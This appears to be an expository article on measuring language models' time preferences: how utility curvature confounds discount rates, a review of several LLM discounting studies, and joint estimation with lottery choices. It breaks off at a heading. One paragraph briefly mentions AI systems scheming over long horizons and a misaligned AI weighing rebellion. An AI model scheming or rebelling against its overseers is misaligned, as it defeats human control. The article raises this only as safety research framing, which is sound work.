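# Separating impatience from risk aversion when measuring AI models' time preferences

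## Why a discount rate depends on how money is valued

Time preference is how much less a chooser values a benefit because it arrives later. Economists usually measure it by offering people a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and researchers now ask large language models the same questions. Suppose a model is indifferent between $100 now and $150 in a year, so that it would wait if the later sum were any larger and take the $100 if it were any smaller. The standard calculation treats the extra $50 as interest and gives a yearly discount rate of 50%.

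That calculation assumes that $150 is worth exactly one and a half times as much to the chooser as $100. If each extra dollar adds less value than the one before, $150 might be worth only a fifth more than $100, and a fairly mild dislike of waiting would then explain the choice. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a survey of research on people, gives the example of someone who is indifferent between $100 this year and $200 next year. That person's discount rate is 100% on dollars, but lower on utility (how much the dollars are worth to them) if $200 is worth less than twice as much to them as $100. According to Cheung (2016), in *Recent Developments in the Experimental Elicitation of Time Preference*, specialists already knew this, and the survey brought it to wider attention. Work on language models often still assumes that value is proportional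 to money. For example, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) calculates an option's value by multiplying its reward by a weight for its delay, so doubling the reward always doubles the value.

### Discounted utility

Most of this research uses the discounted-utility model, which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937. It values a stream of yearly payments x0, x1, x2 and so on as

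D(0)u(x0) + D(1)u(x1) + D(2)u(x2) + …

Here u(x) is the utility of receiving x. The discount function D(t) is the weight on a benefit that arrives after delay t, relative to the same benefit now, so D(0) = 1. The model represents impatience only through D(t) and the value of money only through u. Frederick and colleagues quote Samuelson calling it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, and they attribute the model's success largely to its simplicity and its similarity to the compound-interest formula.

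In Samuelson's version the discount function is exponential:

D(t) = 1/(1 + d)^t

The yearly discount rate d is the same at every delay. It follows that pushing both options back by the same amount of time never changes the choice between them. People often break this rule. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and also prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. A hyperbolic discount function allows for that:

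D(t) = 1/(1 + at)

The hyperbolic discount function, 1/(1 + at) for a delay of t years, drops steeply at first and then flattens, and its discount rate falls as the delay grows. With a = 0.5, it matches a 50% exponential rate at one year, where both functions equal two thirds. At ten years, the exponential function values a benefit at less than 2% of its immediate value, while the hyperbolic function values it at about 17%, equivalent to a constant rate of roughly 20% a year.

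The best-known human data look more like the second curve. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people what later sum would be as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. Frederick and colleagues convert these to yearly rates of 345%, 120% and 19%, assuming continuous compounding and linear utility.

For a person, u is supposed to be the benefit from whatever the money buys. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019) object in *Measuring Time Preferences* that, on that definition, experiments with dated payments require people to spend each payment on the day it arrives, which only someone with no access to savings or credit, or someone completely short-sighted, would do. A language model answering a prompt buys nothing, so its u can only describe how its choices vary with the sums on offer, and "preference" means a regularity in what it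 picks.

### From the choice to the rate

Utility curvature is how far u departs from a straight line. A common way to put a number on it is the power function

u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r)

At r = 0 utility is linear. At r = 0.5 it goes with the square root of the sum, so doubling the money raises utility by about 41%. At r = 1 the function becomes the logarithm. A larger r means a more concave curve, on which each extra dollar adds less than the last. (Some papers report the exponent 1 − r instead, so that their smaller numbers mean more curvature.)

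Take a chooser who is indifferent between x now and y after delay t, with nothing paid on the other date:

u(x) = D(t)u(y)

For r below 1, put in the power function and cancel the common factor. This leaves x^(1−r) = D(t)y^(1−r), or (y/x)^(1−r) = 1/D(t). The ratio y/x is the indifference multiplier m(t), the number of later dollars it takes to match one dollar now. Taking logarithms gives

ln m(t) = −ln D(t)/(1−r)

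An experiment with delayed payments observes the left-hand side of the equation, but both unknowns are on the right. In the example, m(1) = 1.5, so the yearly discount rate is 1.5^(1−r) − 1, which depends heavily on r. The last column of the table instead fixes the discount rate at about 11% and gives the sum a chooser would want in a year in place of $100 now.

| r | Discount rate if $150 in a year matches $100 now | Later sum that matches $100 now if the discount rate is about 11% |
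|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $111 |
| 0.5 | 22% | $123 |
| 0.74 | 11% | $150 |
| 0.9 | 4% | $287 |

Cheung gives the figure of 0.74 as the curvature that *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2008) estimated from Danish adults' choices between lotteries. A language model may not share this curvature, but the estimate shows that a correction of this size is within the human range.

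With continuous compounding, the discount rate is (1 − r) times the linear-utility discount rate, which is the rate computed as if utility were a straight line. If r = 0.74, Thaler's three rates would fall from 345%, 120% and 19% to about 90%, 31% and 5%. The rates still decline with delay because the factor is the same at every delay. So this kind of curvature can make a chooser look far more impatient than it is, but it can't make exponential discounting look hyperbolic.

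The effect of utility curvature on these sums grows quickly with the delay. At an 11% discount rate, a chooser with linear utility would need $287 in ten years to give up $100 now. With r = 0.74 and the same discount rate, it would need nearly $5,800. Reading the second answer as pure impatience would wrongly suggest that the chooser hardly cared about the next decade.

All of this assumes that the chooser values the sums on their own. If a person instead adds them to existing wealth, utility is nearly linear over small stakes. Someone with $50,000 in existing wealth and r = 0.74 who is indifferent between an extra $100 now and an extra $150 in a year has a discount rate of 49.9%, almost the same as the uncorrected 50%. Researchers have often justified linear utility in this way. Frederick and colleagues doubt this justification, because a lot of evidence suggests that people judge gains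 and losses relative to their current position rather than adding them to lifetime wealth. How a language model values the sums is an open question. A prompt that offers $100 or $150 usually mentions no bank balance, so it isn't obvious what the model would add the money to.

When r is 1 or more, the utility of receiving nothing is minus infinity, so the equation above no longer makes sense and some background sum is needed. The equation works when r is below 1, but as r approaches 1, almost any finite multiplier is consistent with hardly any impatience.

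### Why more questions about delay do not help

Researchers usually use a price list, a series of two-option choices in which the later sum rises row by row until the chooser switches to it. Price lists cannot separate D(t) from r as long as every option is a single payment on a single date, even if a researcher runs them at a dozen delays and with many different starting sums.

Benoît and Ok give the general result in *Delay aversion* (2007), and it goes back to a 1982 theorem by Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein. Suppose a chooser ranks dated sums by α^t u(x), where x is the sum, t is the delay in years, u is the utility function, and α is the discount factor, the share of value that survives one year's delay. For any other discount factor β between 0 and 1, raising α^t u(x) to the power ln β/ln α gives β^t v(x), where v is u raised to that same power. Raising positive numbers to a positive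 power preserves their order, so the two formulas rank every pair of dated payments identically. Any discount factor between 0 and 1 can therefore fit the same choices if the utility function is adjusted to match.

In the running example, suppose one chooser has linear utility and a discount factor of two thirds, which is a 50% discount rate. If a second chooser has β = 0.9, which is an 11% discount rate, the required power is 0.26, or r = 0.74. With that curvature, the second chooser will agree with the first about $100 and $150, about $20 and $3,000, and about every other pair of single payments at any two dates. More data of this kind would only make the estimate of their shared multiplier more precise.

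Changing the size of the stakes fails for a related reason. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Mráz and Shenk, 2026) used a grid of money questions to test whether activation steering alters the choices of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Mráz and Shenk computed their vector by subtracting the average activations over short-term answers from the average over long-term answers.

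Their grid pairs $100 now with a later sum between $100 and $10,000, then multiplies both sums by a common factor between 0.3 and 8. The choice between $100 and $150 therefore also appears as $30 against $45 and as $800 against $1,200. They scaled the sums to check whether the model reacts to particular dollar figures instead of the proportion between them, which is a sensible check. But scaling can't reveal curvature if utility is a power function, because multiplying x and y by c puts c^(1−r) on both sides of the indifference equation, where it cancels. The eight versions of each question all give the same equation in D(t) and r.

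People do respond to the size of the stakes. Thaler's respondents were on average indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, between $250 and $350, and between $3,000 and $4,000, so the multiplier fell from 4 to 1.4 to 1.33. Economists call this the magnitude effect. It rules out a single discount function combined with a pure power utility function, but working out how much of any one multiplier comes from the curvature of utility requires measuring utility separately. By 2002 Frederick and colleagues knew of only one study that had tried this for discount rates, by Gretchen Chapman in 1996. Chapman found that utility was strongly concave over the sums in question. Correcting for this gave discount rates well below the dollar rates and a much smaller magnitude effect.

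### Risk, doubt and the other things in a delay choice

Risk matters here, even though both payments are supposed to be certain, because choices about gambles can help measure u. The same bend in u that makes $150 worth less than one and a half times $100 also makes a sure sum more attractive than a gamble with the same average payoff. A gamble that pays out immediately involves no delay, so D(t) drops out and the choice depends on u.

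Under standard expected-utility theory, a chooser weighs utilities by their probabilities. It therefore values an even chance of $100 or nothing the same as a sure $50 if r = 0, a sure $25 if r = 0.5, and a sure $7 or so if r = 0.74. Cheung notes that economists understand how to measure utility better under risk than in any other setting, and that until recently they knew little about how to measure it elsewhere. This is why the most influential correction, joint estimation, uses lottery choices as well as delay choices from the same chooser, and fits curvature and the discount rate to them together.

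Using an r estimated from lotteries assumes that the same function u governs choices about risk and choices about time. Disliking uneven payoffs across the possible outcomes of a gamble is in principle different from disliking uneven payments across years, and Cheung describes the experimental evidence that they match as mixed at best. Risk aversion also needn't come from u. A chooser with linear utility who treats a stated 50% chance as if it were 40% will also swap the gamble for a sure $40. Attributing that choice to the curvature of u gives r = 0.24, but it comes from probability weighting, which doesn't belong in the formula for m(t) when both payments are certain.

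Doubt about whether the later payment will arrive is separate from probability weighting, because the chooser supplies the probability instead of distorting one that the experimenter states. Frederick and colleagues point out that experimenters usually tell people to treat the delayed reward as certain, and that it is unclear whether people do so, or even can. If the chooser privately gives the later sum a probability q of arriving, the indifference equation becomes u(x) = qD(t)u(y). In the $100 and $150 example, setting q to 0.9 lowers the discount rate from 50% to 35% with linear utility, and from 11% to zero with r = 0.74. A chooser with no impatience, human-sized curvature and a one-in-ten suspicion of not getting paid would therefore give the same answer for which the standard calculation gives a 50% discount rate.

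A 1995 experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma suggests how much certainty can matter. They offered one group 100 Dutch florins immediately or 110 in a month, and 82% took the immediate money. A second group was offered the same two options, each with a 50% chance of paying out, and only 39% chose the earlier one. Under expected utility, halving both probabilities multiplies both sides of the comparison by the same number, so neither impatience nor curvature can explain the change. The explanation must involve how people treat certainty. The first group may have seen only the immediate payment as truly safe, and that payment lost its advantage once both options were gambles.

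Frederick and colleagues list several further confounds. People may expect inflation, or expect to be richer later and so need the money less. They may also compare the offer with what they could earn by investing the smaller sum. Their survey analyzes a study by Uri Benzion, Amnon Rapoport and Joseph Yagil, in which respondents had lived through three-digit inflation and had to imagine waiting for money from an institute that was "temporarily short of funds". The respondents' yearly discount rates ran from 9% to 60%. Frederick and colleagues think it possible that confounds explain all of this discounting, leaving no pure time preference. They did not demonstrate this, but the delay choices alone cannot rule it out.

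Separating impatience from curvature matters in practice because two AI models can give the same answers about delayed money and behave differently elsewhere. The impatient model has linear utility and a 50% discount rate, and the patient one has r = 0.74 and an 11% rate. Given a choice between $40 for sure and an even chance of $100, the impatient model gambles and the patient one takes the $40. That choice comes from *Risk-Averse AIs*, in which the research group Forethought argues for training AI systems to value extra resources at a falling rate. Given a choice between $100 at once and a project that returns $20 a year for ten years, the impatient model values the project at about $39 and takes the cash, while the patient one strongly prefers the project. A developer who relied on the 50% figure would wrongly expect the patient model to neglect long projects. Both traits matter for safety.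 Rios-Sialer and colleagues observe that a short-sighted system poses different risks from one that can scheme over long horizons, and Forethought argues that a misaligned but risk-averse AI would often accept a modest payment over a small chance of successful rebellion. Training can also make the two traits harder to tell apart. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that risk-aversion training also increased preferences for myopic rewards, and a rise in r would have that effect on a question about delayed money even if D(t) were unchanged.

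## How language models' discount rates have been measured

Researchers have been asking language models about delayed money since 2023, and the yearly discount rates they report range from under 4% to over 200%. The models look far more impatient than people in some studies and far more patient in others. The studies use different sums, delays, wording and models, but they all calculate the rate with a formula that treats utility as proportional to money, so every rate they report is a linear-utility discount rate.

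### GPT-4 as a survey participant

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer as survey participants paid in tokens. Each question offered 1,000 tokens in one month, or a larger amount one month to three years later. They set the larger amount by compounding 1,000 tokens at one of seven yearly interest rates, from 5% to 200%, so it was between 1,050 and 3,000 tokens for an extra year's wait. Because both payments were in the future, any special preference for money available today could not affect the estimate. They asked the questions in 22 languages and swapped the order of the options half of the time.

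Goli and Singh could not estimate a discount rate for GPT-3.5, because it chose the later option about 22% of the time and this share hardly changed as the interest rate rose from 5% to 200%. GPT-3.5 did respond to the amounts when both options fell on the same date. Goli and Singh conclude that it ranks options by date first and uses the amount only to break ties, which no discount function can describe.

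GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate. To get a discount rate from its choices, they valued a payment x after t years as

V = x/(1 + d)^t

and assumed that the model picks the sooner option with probability

V_sooner^(1/μ) / (V_sooner^(1/μ) + V_later^(1/μ))

The noise parameter μ is close to zero for a chooser that always takes the option with the higher value, and large for one that picks almost at random. Goli and Singh searched for the d and μ that made the observed choices most likely. They took this approach partly from Andersen and colleagues' study of Danish adults, but left out the curved utility function, so the formula for V uses x directly.

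The noise term does not reveal the curvature, even though it uses how often the model picks each option and not only where it switches. Replacing x with x^(1−r) gives exactly the choice probabilities of a linear chooser whose noise is μ/(1−r) and whose yearly growth factor is (1 + d)^(1/(1−r)), so every value of r below 1 fits the data equally well.

GPT-4's estimated discount rates were very high, with a 95% interval of 172% to 195% in languages that can express the future without a special verb form, such as German and Mandarin, and 195% to 221% in the others. The second interval extends above the highest interest rate offered, so it relies partly on extrapolation. When GPT-4 had to reason step by step before choosing, the intervals fell to 121% to 137% and 130% to 147%. The estimates were also lower with real currencies, at 119% for US dollars in English and 129% for Danish kroner in Danish.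 Goli and Singh cite two studies of people in Denmark that found rates of 28% and 25%.

If GPT-4's utility had curvature of r = 0.5, for example, the 119% rate would become 48%, because the square root of 2.19 is 1.48, and the 129% rate would become 51%. Both would still be well above the Danish figures, although those also assume linear utility and would fall with the same correction.

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, reached a similar verdict by working backwards from a fixed later sum. They offered $1,000 after a delay of between one month and 50 years, against an immediate sum between $0 and $1,000. One question, for example, set $1,000 in a month against $920 now. They asked each question 100 times and took the immediate sum at which the model switched in half of its answers. They then fitted

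x = 1000/(1 + kt)

where x is the immediate sum that matches $1,000 after delay t. The reciprocal of k is the delay at which $1,000 is worth only $500 now.

Only three of the nine models tested passed a basic competence test: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The test required a model to value $1,000 less as the delay grew, and to prefer some money later to no money now. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two of Meta's Llama 2 models sometimes chose $0 now over a positive sum later. All three models that passed discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 experiment with the same design.

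The hyperbola fitted GPT-4's choices almost perfectly (R² = 0.99) and Gemini's much less well (R² = 0.57). A good fit supports the curve's overall shape but can't show that discounting alone produced it. If utility has curvature r, the switching points follow (1 + kt)^(−1/(1−r)) instead of 1/(1 + kt). At r = 0.5, k would have to be about 59% smaller to match the observed delay at which $1,000 loses half its value. The two curves separate at longer delays, so very long delays could in principle distinguish them, but only if researchers already knew that the true discount function was a hyperbola.

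### The matching sum as a discount curve

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, mainly studied the shape of the discount curve. They had the model choose between $1,000 now and between 0.5 and 30 times that amount after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay of n months, they fitted a smooth curve to the model's choices and used it to estimate M(n), the multiple at which the model was indifferent between the two options. M(n) is the same quantity as the indifference multiplier m(t). They used its reciprocal as the discount curve and fitted an exponential and a hyperbola to it.

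The hyperbola closely followed the points for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the exponential did not. Across several models, the hyperbola's fit improved with capability. The main analysis by Mazeika and colleagues excluded any model whose answers did not give a consistent curve.

They infer from the hyperbolic shape that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape alone doesn't support this, because a hyperbola can drop a little or a lot before it flattens, depending on the discount parameter k.

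The reciprocal of M(n) equals the discount function only if utility is linear in money. Elsewhere in the same paper, Mazeika and colleagues found that a logarithmic utility curve often fitted very well when they measured how much models value different numbers of lives or amounts of wellbeing. They did not apply that curve to the money in the delay questions.

Curvature in the utility of money could greatly inflate the measured rate. Suppose a model valued money as ln(1 + x), which keeps the utility of nothing at zero, and discounted at a constant 2% a year with continuous compounding. Its matching sums would imply an apparent rate of about 14% at one year and 14.5% at five years. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that GPT-4o values dollars this way. But it gives some support to the finding about the shape of the discount curve, because logarithmic utility makes the apparent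 rate rise slightly with delay, whereas a hyperbola requires it to fall.

### Implied interest rates in newer models

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models released between 2024 and late 2025 to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years, and to explain the choice. The researchers varied the larger sum in fine steps, from $100.10 to $105 at one month, $101 to $120 at one year and $111 to $250 at five years. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the runs.

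A chooser who applied a fixed interest rate i would take the immediate cash whenever the later sum was below a cutoff and wait whenever it was above. With continuous compounding, the cutoff after t years is 100e^(it). Fish and colleagues compared this pattern with the share of runs in which the model waited, for every rate from 0% to 20% in steps of 0.1 percentage points. The model's score is the rate that gives the smallest gap between the two. Its reliability score is one minus that gap, so it is 1 if the model always takes the cash below the cutoff and always waits above it.

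The scores ran from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-5 at 4.9% and Claude 4.5 Opus at 5.3%. Reliability was at least 0.80 for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it tended to be higher in newer models. In a test on six models, giving the user one of 36 different names made almost no difference, and the choice of model accounted for 97.9% of the variation in scores. This suggests that the scores are stable under small changes to the prompt, but a name is a mild change.

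Fish and colleagues also ran the questions with an instruction to follow a stated interest rate between 1% and 20%. The 15 models they tested chose correctly in at least 94% of cases on average, even though the later sums were close to the cutoff, so these models can do the arithmetic. But the instruction also makes linear valuation the right answer, since a user who wants choices consistent with 7% interest is asking the model to compare present values. These results therefore can't show how a model values money without a stated rate.

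Because these rates use continuous compounding, an illustrative r of 0.5 would halve them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 11.4% would become 5.7%, and GPT-5's 4.9% would become about 2.5%. If the models all had the same r, their ranking would not change, but there is no reason to assume they do. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had r = 0.57 and GPT-5 had linear utility, the two would be equally impatient. This matters because Fish and colleagues see such tests mainly as a way to compare models.

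The rates also varied with the delay. GPT-4o's was 12.7% at one month, 6.4% at six months, 5.7% at one year and 6.0% at five years. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the least patient model at most delays, fell from 24.8% at one month to 9.0% at five years. GPT-5 stayed between 4.7% and 5.4%.

GPT-4o's pattern doesn't look much like the hyperbola that Mazeika and colleagues found for it. A hyperbola that gives 12.7% at one month would still give about 12% at one year and 10% at five. Fish and colleagues suggest that models may allow for a cost of switching or waiting, and GPT-4o's figures make this plausible. Its 12.7% rate at one month means that it required about $101.06 to wait, compared with $100.48 at its one-year rate. A fixed charge of about 60 cents for the inconvenience of a delayed payment would explain the gap and would have little effect on the five-year rate. In one of the runs where Gemini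 3 Pro Preview turned down $105 in a month, its explanation mentioned this kind of inconvenience and the risk that the payment might not arrive.

### Prompts that ask for a future or present orientation

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) showed models a whole price list at once. Each row offered a choice between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The sooner payment fell by one cent per row, from 20 cents in the first row to 13 cents in the eighth. The model had to name the first row where it would wait for the later payment. The paper converted that row into a discount factor for the three-week gap, ranging from 0.95 for the most patient answer to 0.62 for the least patient.

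They then told each model to be future-oriented or present-oriented and measured how much its discount factor changed. The largest possible change was 0.33. Of 12 models, only DeepSeek-reasoner and xAI's Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came close to that maximum. Some of the others, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same row in every trial, while the smaller Llama 3 model's answers varied widely. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini were also more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient when the prompt described a national disaster.

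These factors are a very imprecise measure of yearly impatience. A factor of 0.95 over three weeks is a discount rate of about 140% a year. A model that switches in the second row, where waiting three weeks earns one extra cent, could have any yearly rate between zero and 140%. All 16 models in *EconEvals* would switch in that row if they kept to their measured rates. The price list can detect a large response to an instruction, but it can't distinguish a patient model from a fairly impatient one.

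It is also unclear what the instruction changed. A model with a true three-week discount factor of 0.95 would show the full drop to 0.62 if its risk aversion, r, rose from 0 to 0.89 while its impatience stayed the same. A simpler explanation is that a reasoning model treats "be future-oriented" as a request to choose the later payment. If so, the experiment measures how well the model follows instructions.

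### The Kirby questionnaire and choices with a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a questionnaire that psychologists often give to people. Kris Kirby and colleagues published it in 1999. It has 27 choices between a sum today, from $11 to $80, and a larger sum of $25 to $85 after one week to about six months. The scoring formula is again a hyperbola,

V = A/(1 + kD)

where A is the later sum, D is the delay in days and V is its value today. The items cover values of k from about 0.00016, where a person is indifferent between $54 today and $55 in 117 days, to about 0.25, where the same is true of $11 today and $30 in a week. The k that best fits all 27 answers is the person's score.

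People in the comparison group had a discount rate (k) of about 0.013. The language models' rates were below 0.005, between three and eight times lower. One item offers a choice between $19 today and $25 in 53 days. Someone with a k of 0.013 values the delayed $25 at about $15 today and so takes the $19, while a model with a k of 0.004 values it at about $21 and waits.

The effect of reasoning before answering varied between models. It made a 4-billion-parameter model more drawn to immediate money and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. It had also made GPT-4 more patient in Goli and Singh's study.

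Rios-Sialer and colleagues doubted that such a score describes a stable preference, so they also tested whether models respect a deadline. Their 960 prompts offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, which was $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000. Some prompts set a date by which the money had to be useful. When that date was between one and five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time.

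A payment that arrives after the deadline contributes nothing to the goal, so any chooser who prefers more money to less should take the $20,000, whatever its utility curvature or discount rate. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small Alibaba model at the centre of the study, chose the late payment 47% to 53% of the time. The size of the late payment made almost no difference, so large sums do not explain the errors. The model's choice depended mostly on where the options appeared in the prompt.

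The researchers ran the same test on 29 other models. Only leading commercial models chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time: the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3. Even among these, the smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a simple two-way rule that failed at longer horizons. Without a deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had kept the same preference when the options were swapped. A model can therefore answer ordinary delay questions consistently and still fail to use a date that should determine its choice.

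### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement comes partly from using different human benchmarks. If the Kirby curve is extended to a full year, a person with a k of 0.013 would want about $575 in a year to give up $100 now. The models' k values are three to eight times lower, so the equivalent for the models is roughly $160 to $260, a yearly rate of about 60% to 160%. GPT-4's 119% in dollars falls inside that range. Goli and Singh called GPT-4 impatient because they compared it with Danes at 25% to 28%, while Rios-Sialer and colleagues called their models patient. The conversion is rough because a year is about twice the longest delay in the questionnaire, but the two results do not seem to conflict. The questionnaire also uses small sums, which people discount more steeply than large ones.

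*EconEvals* found rates of 4% to 11% in newer models, and no choice of human benchmark can explain the gap between these and GPT-4's 119%. Both the prompts and the models differed. GPT-4 played a survey participant who was receiving the payment, and in the main experiment it had to answer without explaining. The newer models chose for a user and had to give reasons. Asking GPT-4 to reason first lowered its rate by more than 50 percentage points, so the difference in prompts could account for much of the gap. Neither study tested this directly by giving both prompts to the same models.

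The length of the delays explains less of GPT-4's impatience than one might expect. Short delays tend to raise the yearly rate, because a small fixed reward for waiting becomes a large percentage when annualized, but Goli and Singh's delays ran up to three years and overlap with those in *EconEvals*. Their sooner payment was also never immediate, so an attraction to money today can't explain the impatience.

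That leaves curvature, which can explain a gap between a model and people only if it differs between them.

The early GPT-4's utility curvature would have to differ from people's by an implausible amount to explain its higher discount rate. GPT-4's rate of 129% in kroner is about 3.7 times the Danish rate of 25% when both are converted to continuous compounding. If the Danes had the r of 0.74 that Andersen and colleagues estimated, and GPT-4 were equally impatient, it would need an r of about 0.93. Someone with that r would accept about half a cent in place of an even chance of $100. Ross and colleagues tested the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 on gambles and found that it was less risk-averse over gains than people are and did not distort probabilities. If the curvature in those gambles carries over to delayed money, correcting for it would make GPT-4 look even more impatient relative to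 people.

Curvature is a much better candidate for the apparent patience of the newer models. The simple power formula with r = 0.74 reduces the Danes' 25% to about 6%. The *EconEvals* rates lie on both sides of that figure. If those models value money linearly, they may be about as impatient as the Danes and differ from them only in how they value money. (Andersen and colleagues' own correction also takes everyday spending into account and gives the Danes a somewhat higher rate, which would make the models slightly more patient by comparison.)

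Curvature could also explain part of the Kirby result. If people have an r of 0.74 and a model has linear utility, curvature alone can make the model look up to 3.8 times more patient. On the 53-day item, the measured gap is between about 2.5 and 6.3 times, using the logarithm of the multiplier. Curvature could therefore explain the full gap for the least patient models in that range, but for the most patient ones only if they had convex utility, with each extra dollar worth more than the last. How much of the gap curvature explains depends on the models' own r.

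The table sets the measurements side by side. Rates are yearly unless it gives another unit.

| Study | Choice | From choices to a rate | Result | Value of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh | 1,000 tokens in 1 month, or more tokens 1 to 36 months after that | x/(1 + d)^t with a noise term | GPT-4: 172% to 221%, or 121% to 147% with reasoning; 119% in dollars; no usable rate for GPT-3.5 | Linear |
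| Ross and colleagues | $0 to $1,000 now, or $1,000 in 1 month to 50 years | x/(1 + kt) | Three models, all steeper than people | Linear for delay; curved for gambles |
| Mazeika and colleagues | $1,000 now, or 0.5 to 30 times as much in 1 to 60 months | Discount curve = 1/M(n) | GPT-4o close to a hyperbola | Linear for money; logarithmic for other goods |
| Fish and colleagues | $100 now, or $100.10 to $250 in 1 month to 5 years | Interest rate that best fits the switch | 3.8% to 11.4% across 16 models | Linear |
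| Mazyaki and colleagues | 13 to 20 cents in 1 week, or 20 cents in 4 weeks | Ratio of the payments at the switch | Three-week factor of 0.62 to 0.95; two of 12 models respond strongly to orientation prompts | Linear |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, Kirby questionnaire | $11 to $80 today, or $25 to $85 in 1 week to 6 months | A/(1 + kD) | k below 0.005 a day, against 0.013 for people | Linear |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, deadline test | $20,000 in 6 months, or $100,000 to $500,000 in 10 years | None; share of choices that can meet the deadline | Only leading commercial models reach 95% to 100% | No assumption needed |

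## Correcting discount rates with choices between lotteries

Correcting these rates requires a separate measure of curvature, r, which can be estimated from choices between gambles that pay out immediately. Joint estimation fits r and the discount rate d to the same chooser's answers about gambles and about delay. Andersen and colleagues used this method in 2008 to correct the discount rates of Danish adults. Researchers have since asked language models many of the same gamble questions, but usually without the delay questions that the correction also requires.

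### Finding r from gambles

The standard gamble questions are a price list from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002). *Discounting behavior* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2014) gave 413 Danish adults a version with prizes in kroner. Lottery A pays 2,000 or 1,600 kroner, and lottery B pays 3,850 or 100. The higher prize has the same probability p in both lotteries, and p rises row by row from 0.1 to 1. In the first row, B will most likely pay only 100 kroner, so nearly any chooser would prefer A. In the last row, A pays 2,000 kroner for certain and B pays 3,850. The row in which someone switches from A to B gives upper and lower bounds on their r.

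| Probability of the higher prize | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B | r at which A and B are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,760 | 1,600 | −0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1,800 | 1,975 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 1,840 | 2,350 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 1,880 | 2,725 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 1,920 | 3,100 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 1,960 | 3,475 | 1.37 |

A chooser with linear utility switches to B at p = 0.5, the first row where B pays more on average. A chooser with r = 0.74 still takes A at p = 0.7, giving up 845 kroner of average payoff for safety, and switches at p = 0.8. Anyone with an r between 0.68 and 0.97 makes the same choices, so the Danish study used four lists with different prizes, 40 choices in all, to narrow the range.

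Measured risk aversion also depends on the size of the prizes. In a follow-up to *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury report that people were risk-averse even for payments below $5, and became much more so when real cash prizes grew large. Scaling up hypothetical prizes had no significant effect. So an r measured on small gambles may not suit large delayed payments, and the two lists should use similar sums. The difference between real and hypothetical prizes also makes the human benchmark for a language model uncertain, because a model's prizes are nearly always hypothetical.

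### Fitting both lists at once

The first step is to work out how good each lottery is for a candidate value of r. Let ω be background consumption, the money the chooser would have spent anyway. The expected-utility index of a lottery that pays h with probability p and l otherwise is

EU = p·u(ω + h) + (1 − p)·u(ω + l)

where u is the power function with curvature r. Real choosers don't always pick the option with the higher index, so the model predicts a probability instead of a choice:

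P(B) = F((EU_B − EU_A)/μ)

F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, such as F(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). As before, a larger noise term μ makes choices more random.

Delay choices work the same way. Suppose the sooner option pays x at time t and the later one pays y at time t + τ. The discounted-utility index of each option counts both dates, because the chooser still has ω to spend on the date without a payment:

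PV_sooner = D(t)u(ω + x) + D(t + τ)u(ω)

PV_later = D(t)u(ω) + D(t + τ)u(ω + y)

P(later) = F((PV_later − PV_sooner)/ν)

Here ν is a separate noise term, and with exponential discounting D(t) = 1/(1 + d)^t.

The joint log-likelihood adds up the logarithm of the predicted probability of every choice that the chooser actually made:

ln L(r, d, μ, ν) = Σ ln P(lottery choice i | r, μ) + Σ ln P(delay choice j | r, d, ν)

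A computer then searches for the four numbers that make this total as high as possible. Suppose a language model takes lottery B in 45 of 50 answers to one row. If a candidate pair of values for r and μ gives B a 90% chance, the row adds 45 ln 0.9 + 5 ln 0.1, or about −16, to the total. A pair that gives B a 50% chance adds about −35, so the first pair fits this row much better.

The lottery choices almost entirely determine r, and the delay choices determine d given r. Because r appears in both sums, fitting all the choices together carries any uncertainty about r into the confidence interval for d. A researcher who estimated r first and then treated it as known would report too narrow an interval.

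In their 2008 paper, Andersen and colleagues used the ratio form of the choice probability that Goli and Singh later borrowed for GPT-4. Andersen and colleagues switched to differences in their later study because the calculation is more stable when r is close to 1.

### Why the Danish rate fell to 10% and not to 6%

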